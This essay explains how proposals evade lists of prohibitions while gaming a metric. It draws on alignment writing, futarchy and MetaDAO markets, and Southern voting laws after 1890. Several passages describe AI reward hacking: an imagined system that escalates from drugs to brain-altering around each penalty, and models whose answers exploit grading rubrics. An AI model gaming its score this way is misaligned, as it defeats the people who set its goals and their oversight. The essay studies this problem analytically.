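# Policy proposals that obey a list of prohibitions while gaming a metric

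## How a proposal can pass every listed prohibition and still do the harm

An institution that has to choose among many proposals can rank them by a single metric, or measured quantity. A city might rank road plans by how fast traffic moves under each. Futarchy, a form of government proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, would apply this method to a whole state, with voters choosing a measure of welfare and betting markets choosing policies. Any single metric leaves out things that people care about, and a common remedy is a constraint list, which is a fixed, written list of policies or features that no proposal may include. The institution then adopts the highest-scoring proposal that complies with the list.

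An evasive proposal obeys every prohibition on the list and scores well on the metric, but still harms the interest the list was meant to protect. Its author may be honest and unaware of the harm. Searching enough options for high scores tends to turn up evasive proposals even when no one is looking for them.

### Proposers, a metric and a list

Proposers put forward policies. They may be legislators, firms, traders in a market or a computer program. Each policy x has a score on the metric, M(x), and does some amount of harm, H(x), to a protected interest, meaning something people want kept safe that the metric does not count, such as equal access to the vote. P stands for the set of policies that the constraint list prohibits. The institution adopts

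x* = the policy outside P with the highest M(x).

That formula does not include H. An institution that could measure harm reliably would hardly need a list, since it could subtract H from the metric or refuse every policy above some level of harm. People write lists because harm is hard to measure, or because they can agree that certain past policies were harmful without agreeing on a scale. So the drafters describe harmful policies by features that a reader can recognize in a written proposal, and P is only that description. It will cover some policies that would have done little harm and miss some that do a great deal.

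Better drafting narrows the gap but probably cannot close it. Economists have long studied the same difficulty in contracts, which rarely cover every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies their work to the goals that people give machines. Some gaps are drafting errors, but the reason economists cite most often is that a complete contract would be impossible or too expensive to write. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more. Drafters take a similar risk when they plan to extend a constraint list after each bad surprise, because the harm happens before they prohibit it.

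The best-scoring policy that the list permits should sit close to the list's edge. On a map where similar policies are near each other and M is the height of the ground, the list fences off the summit. With no other hill, the highest ground left must lie right against the fence, because from any spot further out a small step in some direction leads upward. If there is a second hill, its top becomes the highest permitted point only once the fence reaches far enough down the first.

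Whether a proposal that just avoids a ban is as harmful as the banned one depends on how the banned one got its score. Sometimes the harm is a by-product that a proposer can remove with little loss of score, and then a ban works well. In other cases the harm produces the score, as when a road plan speeds up cars by taking road space from buses. Similar proposals that avoid the ban and still score as well then do the same kind of harm.

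In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a related result about incomplete metrics. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the optimizer's metric counts only some of them. Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles at some point, every attribute missing from the metric ends at its lowest possible value. If an uncounted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a counted attribute and raise the score, so the optimization would not have settled.

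They illustrate the model with a content platform whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, where the squares of the four quantities can sum to at most 100. The platform starts with 5 of each, for a total of 20. An optimizer that counts only the first two, and can reduce the others to zero, ends with about 7.07 of each of the two it counts. Its metric rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total falls from 20 to 14.1.

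Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the first theorem does not show that the end state must be bad. That takes further conditions on what people value and how far the uncounted attributes can fall. Their model also doesn't contain a list of bans, but the effect of adding one is fairly easy to see. Each ban closes one route by which an optimizer can trade the uncounted attribute for a counted one, and the trade continues as long as another route stays open.

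### Five bans for one harm

An imaginary city scores plans by the average speed of traffic on its main roads. The protected interest is the ability of people without cars to get around. The city is considering six plans. In the last column, one unit of harm is assumed to cancel one unit of gain.

| Plan | Gain on the metric | Harm | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: close the bus lines and open their lanes to cars | 10 | 9 | 1 |
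| Keep the lines but run one bus a day | 9.8 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Move the stops out to the ring road | 9.6 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Carry only riders who book a week ahead | 9.4 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Suspend the lines for repairs, renewable every year | 9.2 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Retime the traffic lights | 6 | 1 | 5 |

With no list of prohibitions, the city adopts plan A. Residents object, and the council prohibits closing a bus line. The winning plan now runs one bus a day, which closes no line. The council sets a minimum number of buses, and the next winning plan moves the stops to the ring road. The council bans moving the stops, then advance booking, then renewable suspensions. The traffic-light plan wins only after this fifth ban.

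Each of the first four bans lowers the metric by 0.2 and leaves the harm at 9, so the net value falls from 1 to 0.2. The fifth ban raises it to 5. A council that stopped after four bans would have done better to pass none. If the council learns of each plan's harm only by carrying it out, residents suffer 45 units of harm before it adopts a benign plan.

The council needs a separate ban for each harmful variant that outscores the best benign plan, so the total of five is specific to this example. If proposers could find a harmful variant at every step of 0.2 from 10 down to 6.2, the council would need twenty bans.

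A broader ban, such as "No plan may reduce the number of trips that residents can make by bus", could replace all five and would probably catch every variant in the table. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), on how AI systems exploit flawed scores, says that a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty that discourages drift, but that the guarantee covers only the quantity the constraint controls. A ban on closing lines guarantees only that the lines continue to exist, while residents wanted to keep their trips. The council had to know that before it could write the better ban.

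Human review of each proposal might seem to fill the gap. Suppose reviewers look for the harm itself, whatever the list says, and miss it only 2% of the time. For one harmful proposal that is a good safeguard. Against 100 variants, with an independent 2% chance of a miss on each, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

With 35 variants, reviewers are more likely than not to miss at least one harmful proposal. To hold that risk at 5% with 100 variants, they could miss only about one harmful proposal in 2,000. A single missed variant is enough to do the harm, provided it outscores the benign plan.

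The figure of 87% depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers' errors on different variants are independent. Near-copies share their flaws, so a reviewer who understands what is wrong with one will tend to catch the rest. If reviewers always caught either all of the variants or none, the risk would stay at 2% however many arrived. But proposers can see which variants failed and revise accordingly, which pushes the risk back up. The figure is best taken as a warning that an error rate per proposal is of little use without knowing how many proposals there will be.

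### The nearest unblocked strategy

Researchers in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, call the plan that ranks highest after a ban the "nearest unblocked strategy". It is the option most like the banned one that the ban does not cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains alignment problems, explains the argument using an imagined AI system whose goal is human happiness.

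At first the system tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it finds that it could give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for that. The system switches to cocaine, and after the programmers ban known drugs, it starts researching a new one that isn't on any list. The programmers ban giving people psychoactive drugs by force, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers add another penalty, and the system goes back to taking out the garbage. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, it is too capable for anyone to edit.

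Each patch in this story works when the programmers apply it. The problem returns when more options become available, because the search settles on a new optimum that makes the smallest change needed to avoid the penalty. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch is adequate, since the system may just not have found the next such option yet.

Arbital gives three preconditions for expecting this pattern. First, the system must choose options by their consequences, or run some similar search, so that whatever led it to the blocked option also leads it to similar ones. Second, the space of options must be rich. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is equivalent to it, but no one can check every chemical or every wording of a statute this way. Third, the designers must lack a complete statement of what they value.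 A chess program needs no endless patching, even though chess is far too complicated for people to list the good moves, because the rules define a win exactly.

A metric-driven institution can meet all of these conditions. Proposers compare policies by their predicted score, legal text allows endless rewording, and the institution wrote a list because it had no full statement of the protected interest. The argument weakens when one condition fails, as when a licensing board chooses among four standard forms and can read all of them.

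The Arbital article compares this with human conduct, though it says people obeying the law are a poor analogy for an algorithm. It claims that when people expect no legal or social penalty for following the letter of a law and ignoring its spirit, outlawing a profitable strategy very often leads to a similar one that barely escapes the wording. The condition about penalties matters because shame, professional reputation and fear of an unsympathetic judge all restrain people who could find such a strategy if they looked. The article cites no statute or industry in support, so the claim has to be judged by the record in fields such as tax and voting law.

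Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that it makes no sense to build a machine to maximize something subject to ad hoc penalties, because the design "looks totally doomed". He took the argument as a reason to discard the whole approach, and was unsure whether he disagreed with the article. Someone designing a new machine can do that, but it helps much less with public institutions, many of which already combine a metric with accumulated prohibitions and cannot start over.

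### Listing what is permitted

Arbital's preferred remedy is to allow only options within categories the designers have actively approved, rather than every policy that isn't banned. Anything nobody thought of is then forbidden by default.

Arbital's companion article *Conservative concept boundary* explains how a system might extend a permitted list beyond its exact entries without extending it too far. In one example, someone has a category of numbers in mind and reveals that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also includes 9⁹⁹⁹, which is nothing like the approved examples. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and includes far fewer numbers. The article recommends boundaries like the second, which are simple but drawn tightly around the approved cases. Another example is a machine that has to make a burrito. If it is shown a burrito poisoned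 with botulinum toxin and labelled as bad, it may still use ricin, and if ricin is added to the bad examples, it may use a radioactive isotope. Showing it several wholesome burritos and asking for something close to them avoids having to list the poisons. When a plan needs an unusual step, the machine can flag that step and ask.

In the invented city, a permitted list whose only entry is "retime the traffic lights" produces the same result as the five bans. But if there were a seventh plan that would gain 8 and do no harm, and nobody on the council had thought of it, the permitted list would exclude it and the city would get a net 5 instead of 8. Whether it is worse to let through a harm with a list of bans or exclude a benefit with a permitted list depends on how bad the harm can get and how much the institution relies on new ideas.

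*Worrying about the Vase* proposed a list of permitted changes for AI agents. Commenters raised a serious objection, that such lists can be needlessly restrictive and that it seems hard to write down all the good consequences of reaching a goal. For example, an agent that cures a disease also changes how long people live, so the list would have to allow for that. One commenter pointed to related research in which the agent asks a human about a few changes outside its list, which recovers some of the lost benefit but requires more review.

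A proposal can also stay within a list of permitted actions and still do harm. The person who suggested the list in *Worrying about the Vase* doubted that it would hold against very capable systems, and Arbital warns that strong optimization may find dangerous instances inside an approved category. For example, permission to "retime the traffic lights" allows a timing that never lets pedestrians cross. Still, a narrow category leaves much less to check for mistakes, and I expect that to matter more than the remaining loopholes when whoever makes the proposals has ordinary ability.

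### Armstrong's reply

All of this assumes a system that treats each ban only as a limit on its actions. A person told not to break the white vase understands not to break the blue one either. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019) asks whether a machine could interpret bans the same way. He agrees that a system told "avoid X" will do nearly what it had planned and narrowly avoid X. He proposes that the system treat the instruction as evidence of what people care about, and allow for the possibility that they forgot to mention other things.

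In Armstrong's example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses one point for every turn it takes. Its makers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby. The robot avoids the baby but crushes some vases, which its makers also valued but had not mentioned. Armstrong then supposes that the robot learns from labelled examples that people value about one in six kinds of object, each a tenth as much as a baby. Faced with unfamiliar objects, the robot now avoids most of them even though no one has told it to. It picks a route that takes nine turns and runs over two objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × (2/6), or about −12.3.

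The robot can also correct for its makers' overconfidence. Suppose they first say they value one object in twelve, then revise that to one in nine and finally to one in six, but turn out to value one in three. A robot that notices the repeated underestimates can go straight to one in three, and then risks crushing only one object.

The example has one unknown number, and the designers told the robot to estimate it. Real omissions are often things nobody has thought to quantify. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how the system could discover an error that its makers had treated as impossible. Armstrong answered that the last part of his proposal was "more aspirational" and underdeveloped. He had shown that the problem can be overcome in certain circumstances, but he had not provided a general method.

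Later work with language models gives the idea some support. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models judge cases under 56 written rules and found that most tended to read the rules broadly, although most read a rule about being ethical and avoiding racism and sexism more narrowly. The models were acting as judges and had no score to gain from a narrow reading.

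In a harder test, described in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write tasks together with rubrics, the weighted criteria for grading answers. An adversary then wrote answers that met the criteria while being as useless as possible. Nearly 99% of the task-rubric pairs proved hackable under a strict definition, which required an honest answer to beat the useless one by a clear margin for the rubric to pass. After up to two rounds of repair, the adversary still beat some of the rubrics, each time through a new loophole. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) likewise found that turning each loophole into a new prohibition drove the search towards subtler loopholes, and the search never settled.

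Repairing the rubrics still helped. Dai and colleagues added the exploits to the instructions for writing later rubrics, and a 9-billion-parameter model trained with the full method scored 10.9 points higher on a medical benchmark than one trained on unrepaired rubrics, though the adversary accounted for only 2.7 of those points. About four fifths of the repairs that survived testing added something a good answer must contain, and the rest penalized an error. The rubric writer generalized from patches, much as Armstrong hoped, but the model being graded continued to optimize for its score.

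That difference limits how much the reply can help an institution. Armstrong's machine aims to do what its makers intended but is unsure what that is. A firm looking for a gap in a regulation usually knows what the regulator intended and gains nothing by following it. Armstrong himself says his option is unavailable in such principal-agent problems, where one party acts for another but has different aims, because a fuller statement of the goal only gives a better-informed agent more ways to misbehave. The task of generalizing from the bans therefore falls to a judge, a reviewer or the drafter of the next list.

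### Rules, standards and tests of purpose and effect

In law, a rule is a constraint that is fully specified before anyone acts, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. People can check their plans against it in advance, but they can also plan to stop just short of breaking it.

A standard is a constraint, such as a duty to drive at a "reasonable" speed, whose exact requirements are decided when someone judges a case. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that standards typically cost less than rules to create but more to interpret and apply.

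Under a purpose test, a measure fails because of the aim behind it. In the 1977 zoning case *Arlington Heights* (U.S. Reports), the United States Supreme Court required proof of a racially discriminatory intent or purpose and held that disproportionate impact alone was not enough.

Under an effects test, a measure fails if it harms a protected group or interest, whatever its wording or aim. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971; Teaching American History), the Supreme Court applied such a test to an employer's diploma and testing requirements. It held that good intent does not redeem requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority workers and are unrelated to measuring ability to do the job.

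The plan to run one bus a day passes the rule against closing bus lines. It would probably fail a standard that forbids "unreasonable" cuts in service, if the judge is willing to call the cut unreasonable. It might well pass a purpose test, since the planners may have wanted only faster traffic and never thought about bus riders. It would fail an effects test, as would plan A and the other three variants, but someone would then have to estimate how many trips people had lost, which the city left out of its metric.

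## Hanson's futarchy and its protections for rights

Futarchy is among the most detailed published plans for running a government on a single metric. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2007) starts from the claim that democracies often adopt policies that informed people knew were bad, while betting markets are good at gathering scattered information. Elected representatives would define welfare and oversee its measurement. Under the basic rule in his manifesto, *Futarchy*, a proposal becomes law when a betting market clearly estimates that it would increase expected national welfare. Hanson wanted companies and government agencies to try the idea before any nation did.

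### How a proposal becomes law

In the paper's illustrative rules, anyone may propose a policy by paying a $100,000 fee, and gets back ten times that if the policy passes. The proposal must state what people have to do to comply, which earlier policies it replaces, and the short period in which it can pass.

Traders then bet on what welfare will be if the policy passes. Let W be the official welfare score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let N be the event that the new policy passes. One asset pays $W if N happens, and another pays a flat $1 if N happens. Both are worthless otherwise, so a trader who swaps one for the other only has to consider futures in which the policy passes. If one welfare asset trades for 0.52 flat assets, traders expect a score of about 0.52 under the policy. This rate estimates E[W|N], the expected value of W given N. A parallel market estimates E[W|Q], where Q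 is the status quo. Hanson also describes a version with "called-off" bets, in which people trade for ordinary money and the exchange cancels every trade if its condition isn't met.

The policy passes if E[W|N] is clearly higher than E[W|Q]. Under the illustrative rules, the difference must average at least twice the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell in each of two consecutive weeks. But another market, where traders bet on welfare as the representatives will define it a year later, can veto the policy if it estimates that welfare would be clearly lower with the policy than without it. Hanson added this veto to catch mistakes in the welfare formula that the representatives would be too slow to fix. Without a veto, the policy becomes law immediately.

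Agencies measure welfare afterwards, and the bets pay out according to their figures. Hanson's simplest measure is a long-run average of the square root of GDP, discounted by a few percent a year. Representatives could add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality or happiness. To make corruption harder, the government could have several agencies measure the same thing and use the median.

### A violation count and a court

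One of the 33 objections in the paper is that futarchy does not guarantee basic rights. Hanson answers it with two protections. The government could count violations of rights and give them a large negative weight in the welfare measure, and the constitution could empower courts to reject policies that violate certain stated rights. Under his final design, a valid policy also may not substantially change how the government defines or measures welfare.

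These protections should work well against open violations. A hypothetical example, not from Hanson, shows how a less open violation could get past both.

A country has a welfare score of 500 points. People plan 1,000 peaceful protests a year, and officials forbid or break up 40 of them. The agency records each as a violation and subtracts 0.05 points. The constitution says that the government shall not prohibit peaceful assembly. One proposal would ban protests in city centres, which would help shops and traffic. Another would require the organizers of any large gathering to buy liability insurance for $20,000. Each would prevent 600 protests, and officials would still stop 4% of the remaining 400.

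| | City-centre ban | Insurance requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Economic gain, in points | +3.0 | +2.9 |
| Protests prevented | 600 | 600 |
| Change in recorded violations | +576 | −24 |
| Effect of that change on welfare | −28.8 | +1.2 |
| Change in measured welfare | −25.8 | +4.1 |

Traders would reject a ban on protests, and a court would strike it down if they didn't. Requiring insurance for protests wouldn't add to the count of violations, because organizers who can't afford insurance would never hold a protest for an official to stop. Recorded violations would fall from 40 to 16, so the agency would report an improvement in freedom of assembly.

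A court that checks only the stated right would probably uphold the requirement too, since it prohibits nothing and anyone with insurance may gather. The rule against tampering with measurement does not clearly apply, because the agency counts as it did before. A judge could decide that an unaffordable price amounts to a prohibition, and a court that applied an effects test almost certainly would. Hanson doesn't specify which test courts should use.

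A broader measure would help. Hanson argues that the welfare formula should include everything that matters substantially, even if the best available measure is noisy, and suggests that independent commissions could rate things as vague as the beauty of city centres. If the representatives set up a commission to rate freedom of assembly as a whole, and it looked beyond the official records, it would catch far more than a count of official refusals and might well notice 600 missing protests.

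### Why traders would not object

Suppose an asset pays $1 for each point of welfare if the insurance requirement passes. A trader who knows about the missing protests still values it at $504.10, because the agency won't subtract anything for them. If she sells 1,000 of these assets at $499 each as a matter of conscience, and the requirement passes anyway, she loses $5,100.

If her selling keeps the price low enough to defeat the proposal, the exchange cancels her trades and she loses nothing. But that takes a lot of money, because everyone else can see a bargain and buy from her until the price recovers. Hanson relies on the same process to defeat manipulators. When traders can tell that someone is trading for reasons other than information, they trade against that person and keep the price from moving. Hanson doesn't discuss conscientious objectors, but his argument implies that the same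 process would work against them. The proposer stands to collect $1 million on a $100,000 fee, and so has a good reason to look for proposals like this one.

Hanson concedes that speculators should raise measured welfare as much as possible, and that they can do this by increasing the error in the measure as well as by making people better off. He answers that businesses face the same difficulty in rewarding managers and usually cope, and that any government guided by crude statistics runs a similar risk. The comparison with business seems too generous to futarchy. A company's board can dismiss a manager who met a target destructively, whereas futarchy's basic rule gives no official a general power to refuse a policy that has passed the market.

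In the veto market, a trader who spotted the harm could profit from pointing it out, even if a correction were unlikely. If the representatives changed the formula within a year to count deterred protests, the insurance requirement would score −25.9 instead of +4.1. If the probability of that change is r, the expected effect is 4.1 − 30r, which is negative once r exceeds about 14%. In this example, the market is a better safeguard than the count or the court, but it depends on representatives wanting to make the correction. A majority that finds protests a nuisance might leave the formula alone, and traders would expect that.

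### If a court might strike the policy down later

A defender of futarchy could reply that traders would also account for a later court ruling, but that would depend on what happens to the bets.

Say there is a probability q that a court strikes down the insurance requirement soon after it passes, and that undoing it costs 1 point of welfare. If the bets stand, traders expect a change of

(1 − q) × 4.1 − q × 1.

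The expected change is 1.55 points at q = 50% and reaches zero at about 80%. A likely ruling therefore lowers the price, and the requirement could then fail the test that the difference be clear. But if undoing the requirement did not hurt the metric, the expected change would stay positive unless the ruling was certain. The price reflects the harm a ruling would do to the metric, but not the lost protests.

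If the exchange cancels the bets when a court strikes the policy down, even that signal disappears. Traders then win or lose money only if the policy survives, so they expect 4.1 points whether q is 5% or 95%. This assumes that surviving in court is otherwise unrelated to how the policy will score. Hanson's rule refers to welfare "conditional on approving" a policy, which suggests that the bets would stand, but he doesn't say what happens to them after an annulment.

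Whether the bets stand may not matter much for an evasive proposal, since its wording already gives it a good chance in court. With q at 5%, the expected change is about 3.8 points if the bets stand and 4.1 if they don't. A court ruling before the market opens would avoid the pricing problem, though the court could still miss the harm.

### Organizations that already use decision markets

No country has adopted futarchy, but some cryptocurrency projects have. The best known is MetaDAO, an organization on the Solana blockchain that runs decision markets for itself and for other projects. In February 2025, it took on Hanson as an adviser after putting the question to its own market (CoinDesk, 2025). The metric in these markets is the price of a project's token, a tradable digital asset. According to Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*, trading lasts three days, and a proposal passes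 if the token's average price conditional on passing is at least 3% above its average price conditional on failing. The sums are small by government standards; Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* (2026) puts MetaDAO's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $556,000.

Traders have stopped several attempts to buy tokens cheaply. One proposal would have sold two venture capital firms $6 million of MetaDAO's token at about 30–40% below the market price, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* describes a bidder who spent $250,000 trying to move the markets so that he could buy $50,000 of tokens at a discount, but failed. Pine Analytics' *The Bull Case for $META* finds that proposals for discounted purchases usually fail, while proposals to increase a team's spending allowance almost always pass.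 Traders had good reason to object to the discounted sales, because selling tokens too cheaply lowers the metric itself.

A decision about Ranger Finance, another project, affected people whose interests the token price leaves out. In March 2026 its token holders proposed liquidating the treasury, alleging that the company had misstated its 2025 revenue. The proposal passed after three days of trading, and SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance liquidation divides opinions on futarchic markets* reports that $5.04 million came out of the treasury and trading pools for redistribution. Supporters thought the liquidation protected investors. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance winds down* (2026) reports the complaint that it disrupted plans for staffing, suppliers and growth. If the allegation was true, the holders had good grounds to take their money back, so this is weak evidence of extraction. But it shows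 that a decision market can cut off a company's budget without anyone pricing the effect on its staff.

The public record from 2024 to 2026 seems to contain no undisputed case of a proposal that kept to the written rules while extracting value. The closest is the June 2026 buyout of holders of the ZKFG token. Live Bitcoin News' *ZKFG buyout battle escalates as Zinc moves to block new MetaDAO proposal* (2026) gives the background. The project raised $969,000 through MetaDAO to build a privacy tool, failed to attract users and refunded about $500,000. Its team then used ZKFG's treasury to build Zinc, a mining game that became very profitable and had its own token. No signed document tied Zinc's intellectual property to the original project. In a filing on Blockworks, the issuer promised the treasury all fees from the project's "privacy services", which arguably exclude a mining game. But in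 another document on Blockworks, the issuer says that ZKFG represents collective ownership of all the project's intellectual property, so the written terms did not settle whether ZKFG holders had a claim to Zinc.

The buyout offered $0.15 a token and would transfer the intellectual property to Zinc's operator. Holders of about 65% of the tokens in circulation backed it. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's futarchy just executed its first onchain take private as ZKFG-008 passes* (2026) reports that the price conditional on passing closed at $0.1614, the price conditional on failing closed at $0.1545, and the expected payout was $450,000 to $585,000. According to Solana Compass' *ZINC blocks MetaDAO buyout proposal as governance dispute heads to private talks*, Zinc's annualized revenue was then about $57.8 million, 1% of which was owed to ZKFG's treasury. At that rate the treasury would have received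 about $578,000 a year, so the buyout cost roughly one year of its share.

One holder, the founder of another crypto company, put the fair value at $2.15 or more, about 14 times the offer, and accused the project of siphoning off value. Others replied that he was a speculator whose trade had gone wrong, according to SolanaFloor's *New $ZINC Proposal Promises Buyout and Airdrop to Early Supporters*. The backers also promised early holders about $90,000 of Zinc's token. The market prices can't show who was right, because they only compare outcomes with and without the buyout, and the token would be worth little either way if the team had already moved value out of ZKFG. The price conditional on passing was also above the $0.15 offer, so it was not simply a forecast of the payout. Traders may have doubted that the buyout money would arrive, or some may have wanted the proposal to pass for their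 own reasons.

An earlier version of the buyout had also passed, but the organizers then declared it invalid because escrow arrangements were missing and the instructions were faulty. These markets therefore already face the practical problem of proposals being annulled after they are adopted.

A 2026 forum post, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, describes how a proposer could exploit the comparison. In one hypothetical example, a company asks for a $500,000 grant for services worth $100,000 and threatens to withdraw support if it doesn't get the money. The token would be worth 0.99 with the grant and 0.965 without it, so the grant passes easily, although the token would have stayed at 1.00 without the threat. In another, a proposer receives $300,000 for work that would cost $180,000, under terms that let him choose whether to do it. He spends $120,000 propping up the price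 until the proposal passes, then skips the work without breaking the agreement.

A commenter thought real traders would resist more, because an organization that approves one such payment will probably approve others. He said he would discount a token by 5–10% for a proposal that extracted only 1–2%. The post's author asked how one approval would cause the next, given that the market judges every proposal by the same rule. The failed discount purchases fit the commenter's view, at least for harm that holders can see in the token price. Traders have no such reason to mark down a policy like the insurance requirement, because more policies like it would keep raising the metric.

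## Southern voting restrictions after the Fifteenth Amendment, 1890 to 1965

The Fifteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1870, works like a short constraint list. It bars the federal government and the states from denying or abridging a citizen's right to vote "on account of race, color, or previous condition of servitude". The Supreme Court explained in *Guinn v. United States* (1915) that the amendment does not itself give anyone the right to vote and that states kept their other powers over who votes. A state could require voters to pay a tax, pass a reading test or live in one district for a year, as long as the requirement was not based on race.

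Between 1890 and about 1910, white Democrats across the South used this freedom to remove nearly all Black voters. This was their aim, and they had no metric to raise, so the case is simpler than one in which the harm is a side effect of pursuing a metric. It is also unusually well documented, because judges wrote down what the drafters were doing.

### Mississippi's convention of 1890

Under Mississippi's constitution of 1869, nearly any man of 21 could vote after six months in the state and one month in the county. In 1890 a convention wrote a new constitution and put it into force without voter approval. None of the new voting requirements mentioned race.

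A voter now needed two years' residence in the state and one year in his election district, though ministers needed only six months in the district. A tenant farmer who moved to the next farm could lose his vote for a year if a district line ran between the two farms.

The convention also imposed a poll tax, a flat tax per person, of $2 a year on most men aged 21 to 60, with the money going to schools. To vote, a man had to show the election officers proof that he had paid all his taxes for the two previous years by 1 February of the election year, nine months before a November election.

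Mississippi took the vote from people convicted of bribery, burglary, theft, arson, obtaining money or goods under false pretences, perjury, forgery, embezzlement or bigamy, but not from those convicted of murder or robbery. The convention had picked offences that its members thought Black men were more likely to commit. The state did not add murder to the list until 1968.

From 1892, everyone had to register again and pass a further test. An applicant had to be able to read any section of the state constitution, understand it when someone read it to him, or give a "reasonable interpretation" of it. The second and third options let a registrar pass a white man who could not read. Because the registrar also judged the answers, he could ask a white applicant about a one-line clause and a Black applicant about a long technical one, then fail the Black applicant whatever he said.

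The convention had a fallback in case too many Black men qualified to vote anyway. It distributed legislative seats so that white-majority counties would control the legislature. A candidate for governor needed a majority of both the popular vote and the "electoral votes", which followed the same distribution as the seats. If no candidate won both, the state's house of representatives chose between the two with the most popular votes.

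### Two courts read the Mississippi constitution

The Mississippi Supreme Court described the convention's method in *Ratliff v. Beale* (1896), a dispute over a piece of furniture that the sheriff of Hinds County had seized to collect Ambus Beale's poll tax. Household furniture of modest value was exempt from taxation, and the constitution made the poll tax "a lien only upon taxable property". The court had to decide whether that phrase barred the sheriff from seizing exempt goods.

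The state's lawyers wanted the money for the schools. J. A. P. Campbell, arguing for the sheriff in *Ratliff v. Beale*, said if officials could not seize exempt property, probably nine tenths of the men who owed the tax would escape it, and the tax would be a sham. He did not believe the convention had pretended to help schools while arranging for the tax to go unpaid.

Chief Justice Cooper concluded that the convention meant the poll tax primarily as "a clog upon the franchise" and only incidentally as a source of revenue. The harder officials pressed people to pay, the more of them would pay and be able to vote. Since most of the men the convention wanted to exclude owned nothing taxable, Cooper reasoned that it must have intended to leave payment up to them, and the sheriff lost the case.

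Cooper was just as frank about the other provisions, writing that the convention "swept the circle of expedients" to obstruct Black voting within the limits of the federal constitution. He said that because it could not discriminate against the Black race as such, it "discriminated against its characteristics", which he listed as carelessness, landlessness and a tendency to move short distances. The stereotypes were racist, but the passage precisely describes a search for the nearest unblocked strategy. The drafters looked for traits they believed were more common among Black men than white men, and wrote a rule about each one.

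Two years later the same constitution came before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898). An all-white grand jury in Washington County had indicted Henry Williams, a Black man, for murder, and an all-white trial jury had convicted him. Only qualified voters could serve on juries, so the voting rules also kept Black men off juries. Williams's lawyer, Cornelius J. Jones, argued that the rules let officials register or reject anyone they liked, and quoted Cooper's opinion to show what the convention had intended.

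The justices replied that "nothing tangible can be deduced from this". They said the rules applied to "weak and vicious white men as well as weak and vicious black men", and that members of either race could avoid them by paying taxes and staying out of crime. The convention's purpose mattered to the court only if the laws themselves, or the officials applying them, carried it out.

To show that officials had used their discretion against Black voters, Williams would have needed evidence like that in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco had required permission to run a laundry in a wooden building. Its supervisors refused Yick Wo and 200 other Chinese applicants, and approved all but one of the applicants who were not Chinese. Williams's motion alleged such discrimination by officials in his county but gave no comparable counts. The court held that he had shown only that "evil was possible"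 under the laws, and upheld his death sentence.

The admission of purpose in *Ratliff* was unusually clear and would easily have satisfied a purpose test if the justices had been willing to apply one. South Carolina had already written similar rules into its constitution in 1895, and Louisiana, North Carolina, Alabama and Virginia did the same between 1898 and 1902.

### Oklahoma's grandfather clause and its replacement

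Many white men could not read, and the people who wrote the literacy tests did not want to exclude them. Mississippi relied on registrars to let these men through. Other states, including Louisiana in 1898, adopted grandfather clauses, which excused a man from the test if he or his ancestors had been able to vote before a certain date.

Oklahoma's 1910 version required voters to read and write any section of the state constitution. It exempted anyone who could vote on or before 1 January 1866, anyone then living in a foreign country, and their descendants. The foreign-country provision covered white immigrants. Hardly any Black men could vote anywhere in 1866, four years before the Fifteenth Amendment. According to Graber and Whittington's *Guinn and Beal v. United States*, only 57 of the 55,684 Black people in Oklahoma in 1900 met the standard.

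A criminal case ended the clause. Federal prosecutors charged two election officials, Frank Guinn and J. J. Beal, with conspiring to deprive Black citizens of their votes. The officials' lawyers argued that the clause did not mention race, and that courts could not look for a hidden motive behind it or judge it by its results. The U.S. Supreme Court avoided this objection by asking what other purpose the date could serve. It said there was no "peculiar necromancy" in 1866 that made people who could vote then any fitter to vote later. The only purpose it could find was to restore the conditions that the amendment had abolished.

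The federal government had conceded in *Guinn* that a literacy test was lawful by itself, and the court agreed. It struck down Oklahoma's test along with the grandfather clause only because the text expressly said that the exempt group must never have to take it. The ruling did not affect states whose literacy tests applied to everyone on paper, even if registrars enforced them selectively.

In February 1916, eight months after the decision, a special session of Oklahoma's legislature preserved the exemption through a new registration requirement for voting. Registrars had to automatically enrol everyone who had voted in 1914. Most of these voters were white because the grandfather clause had applied to that election. Any other qualified citizen who did not apply between 30 April and 11 May 1916, or by 30 June if he had been ill or away, could never register.

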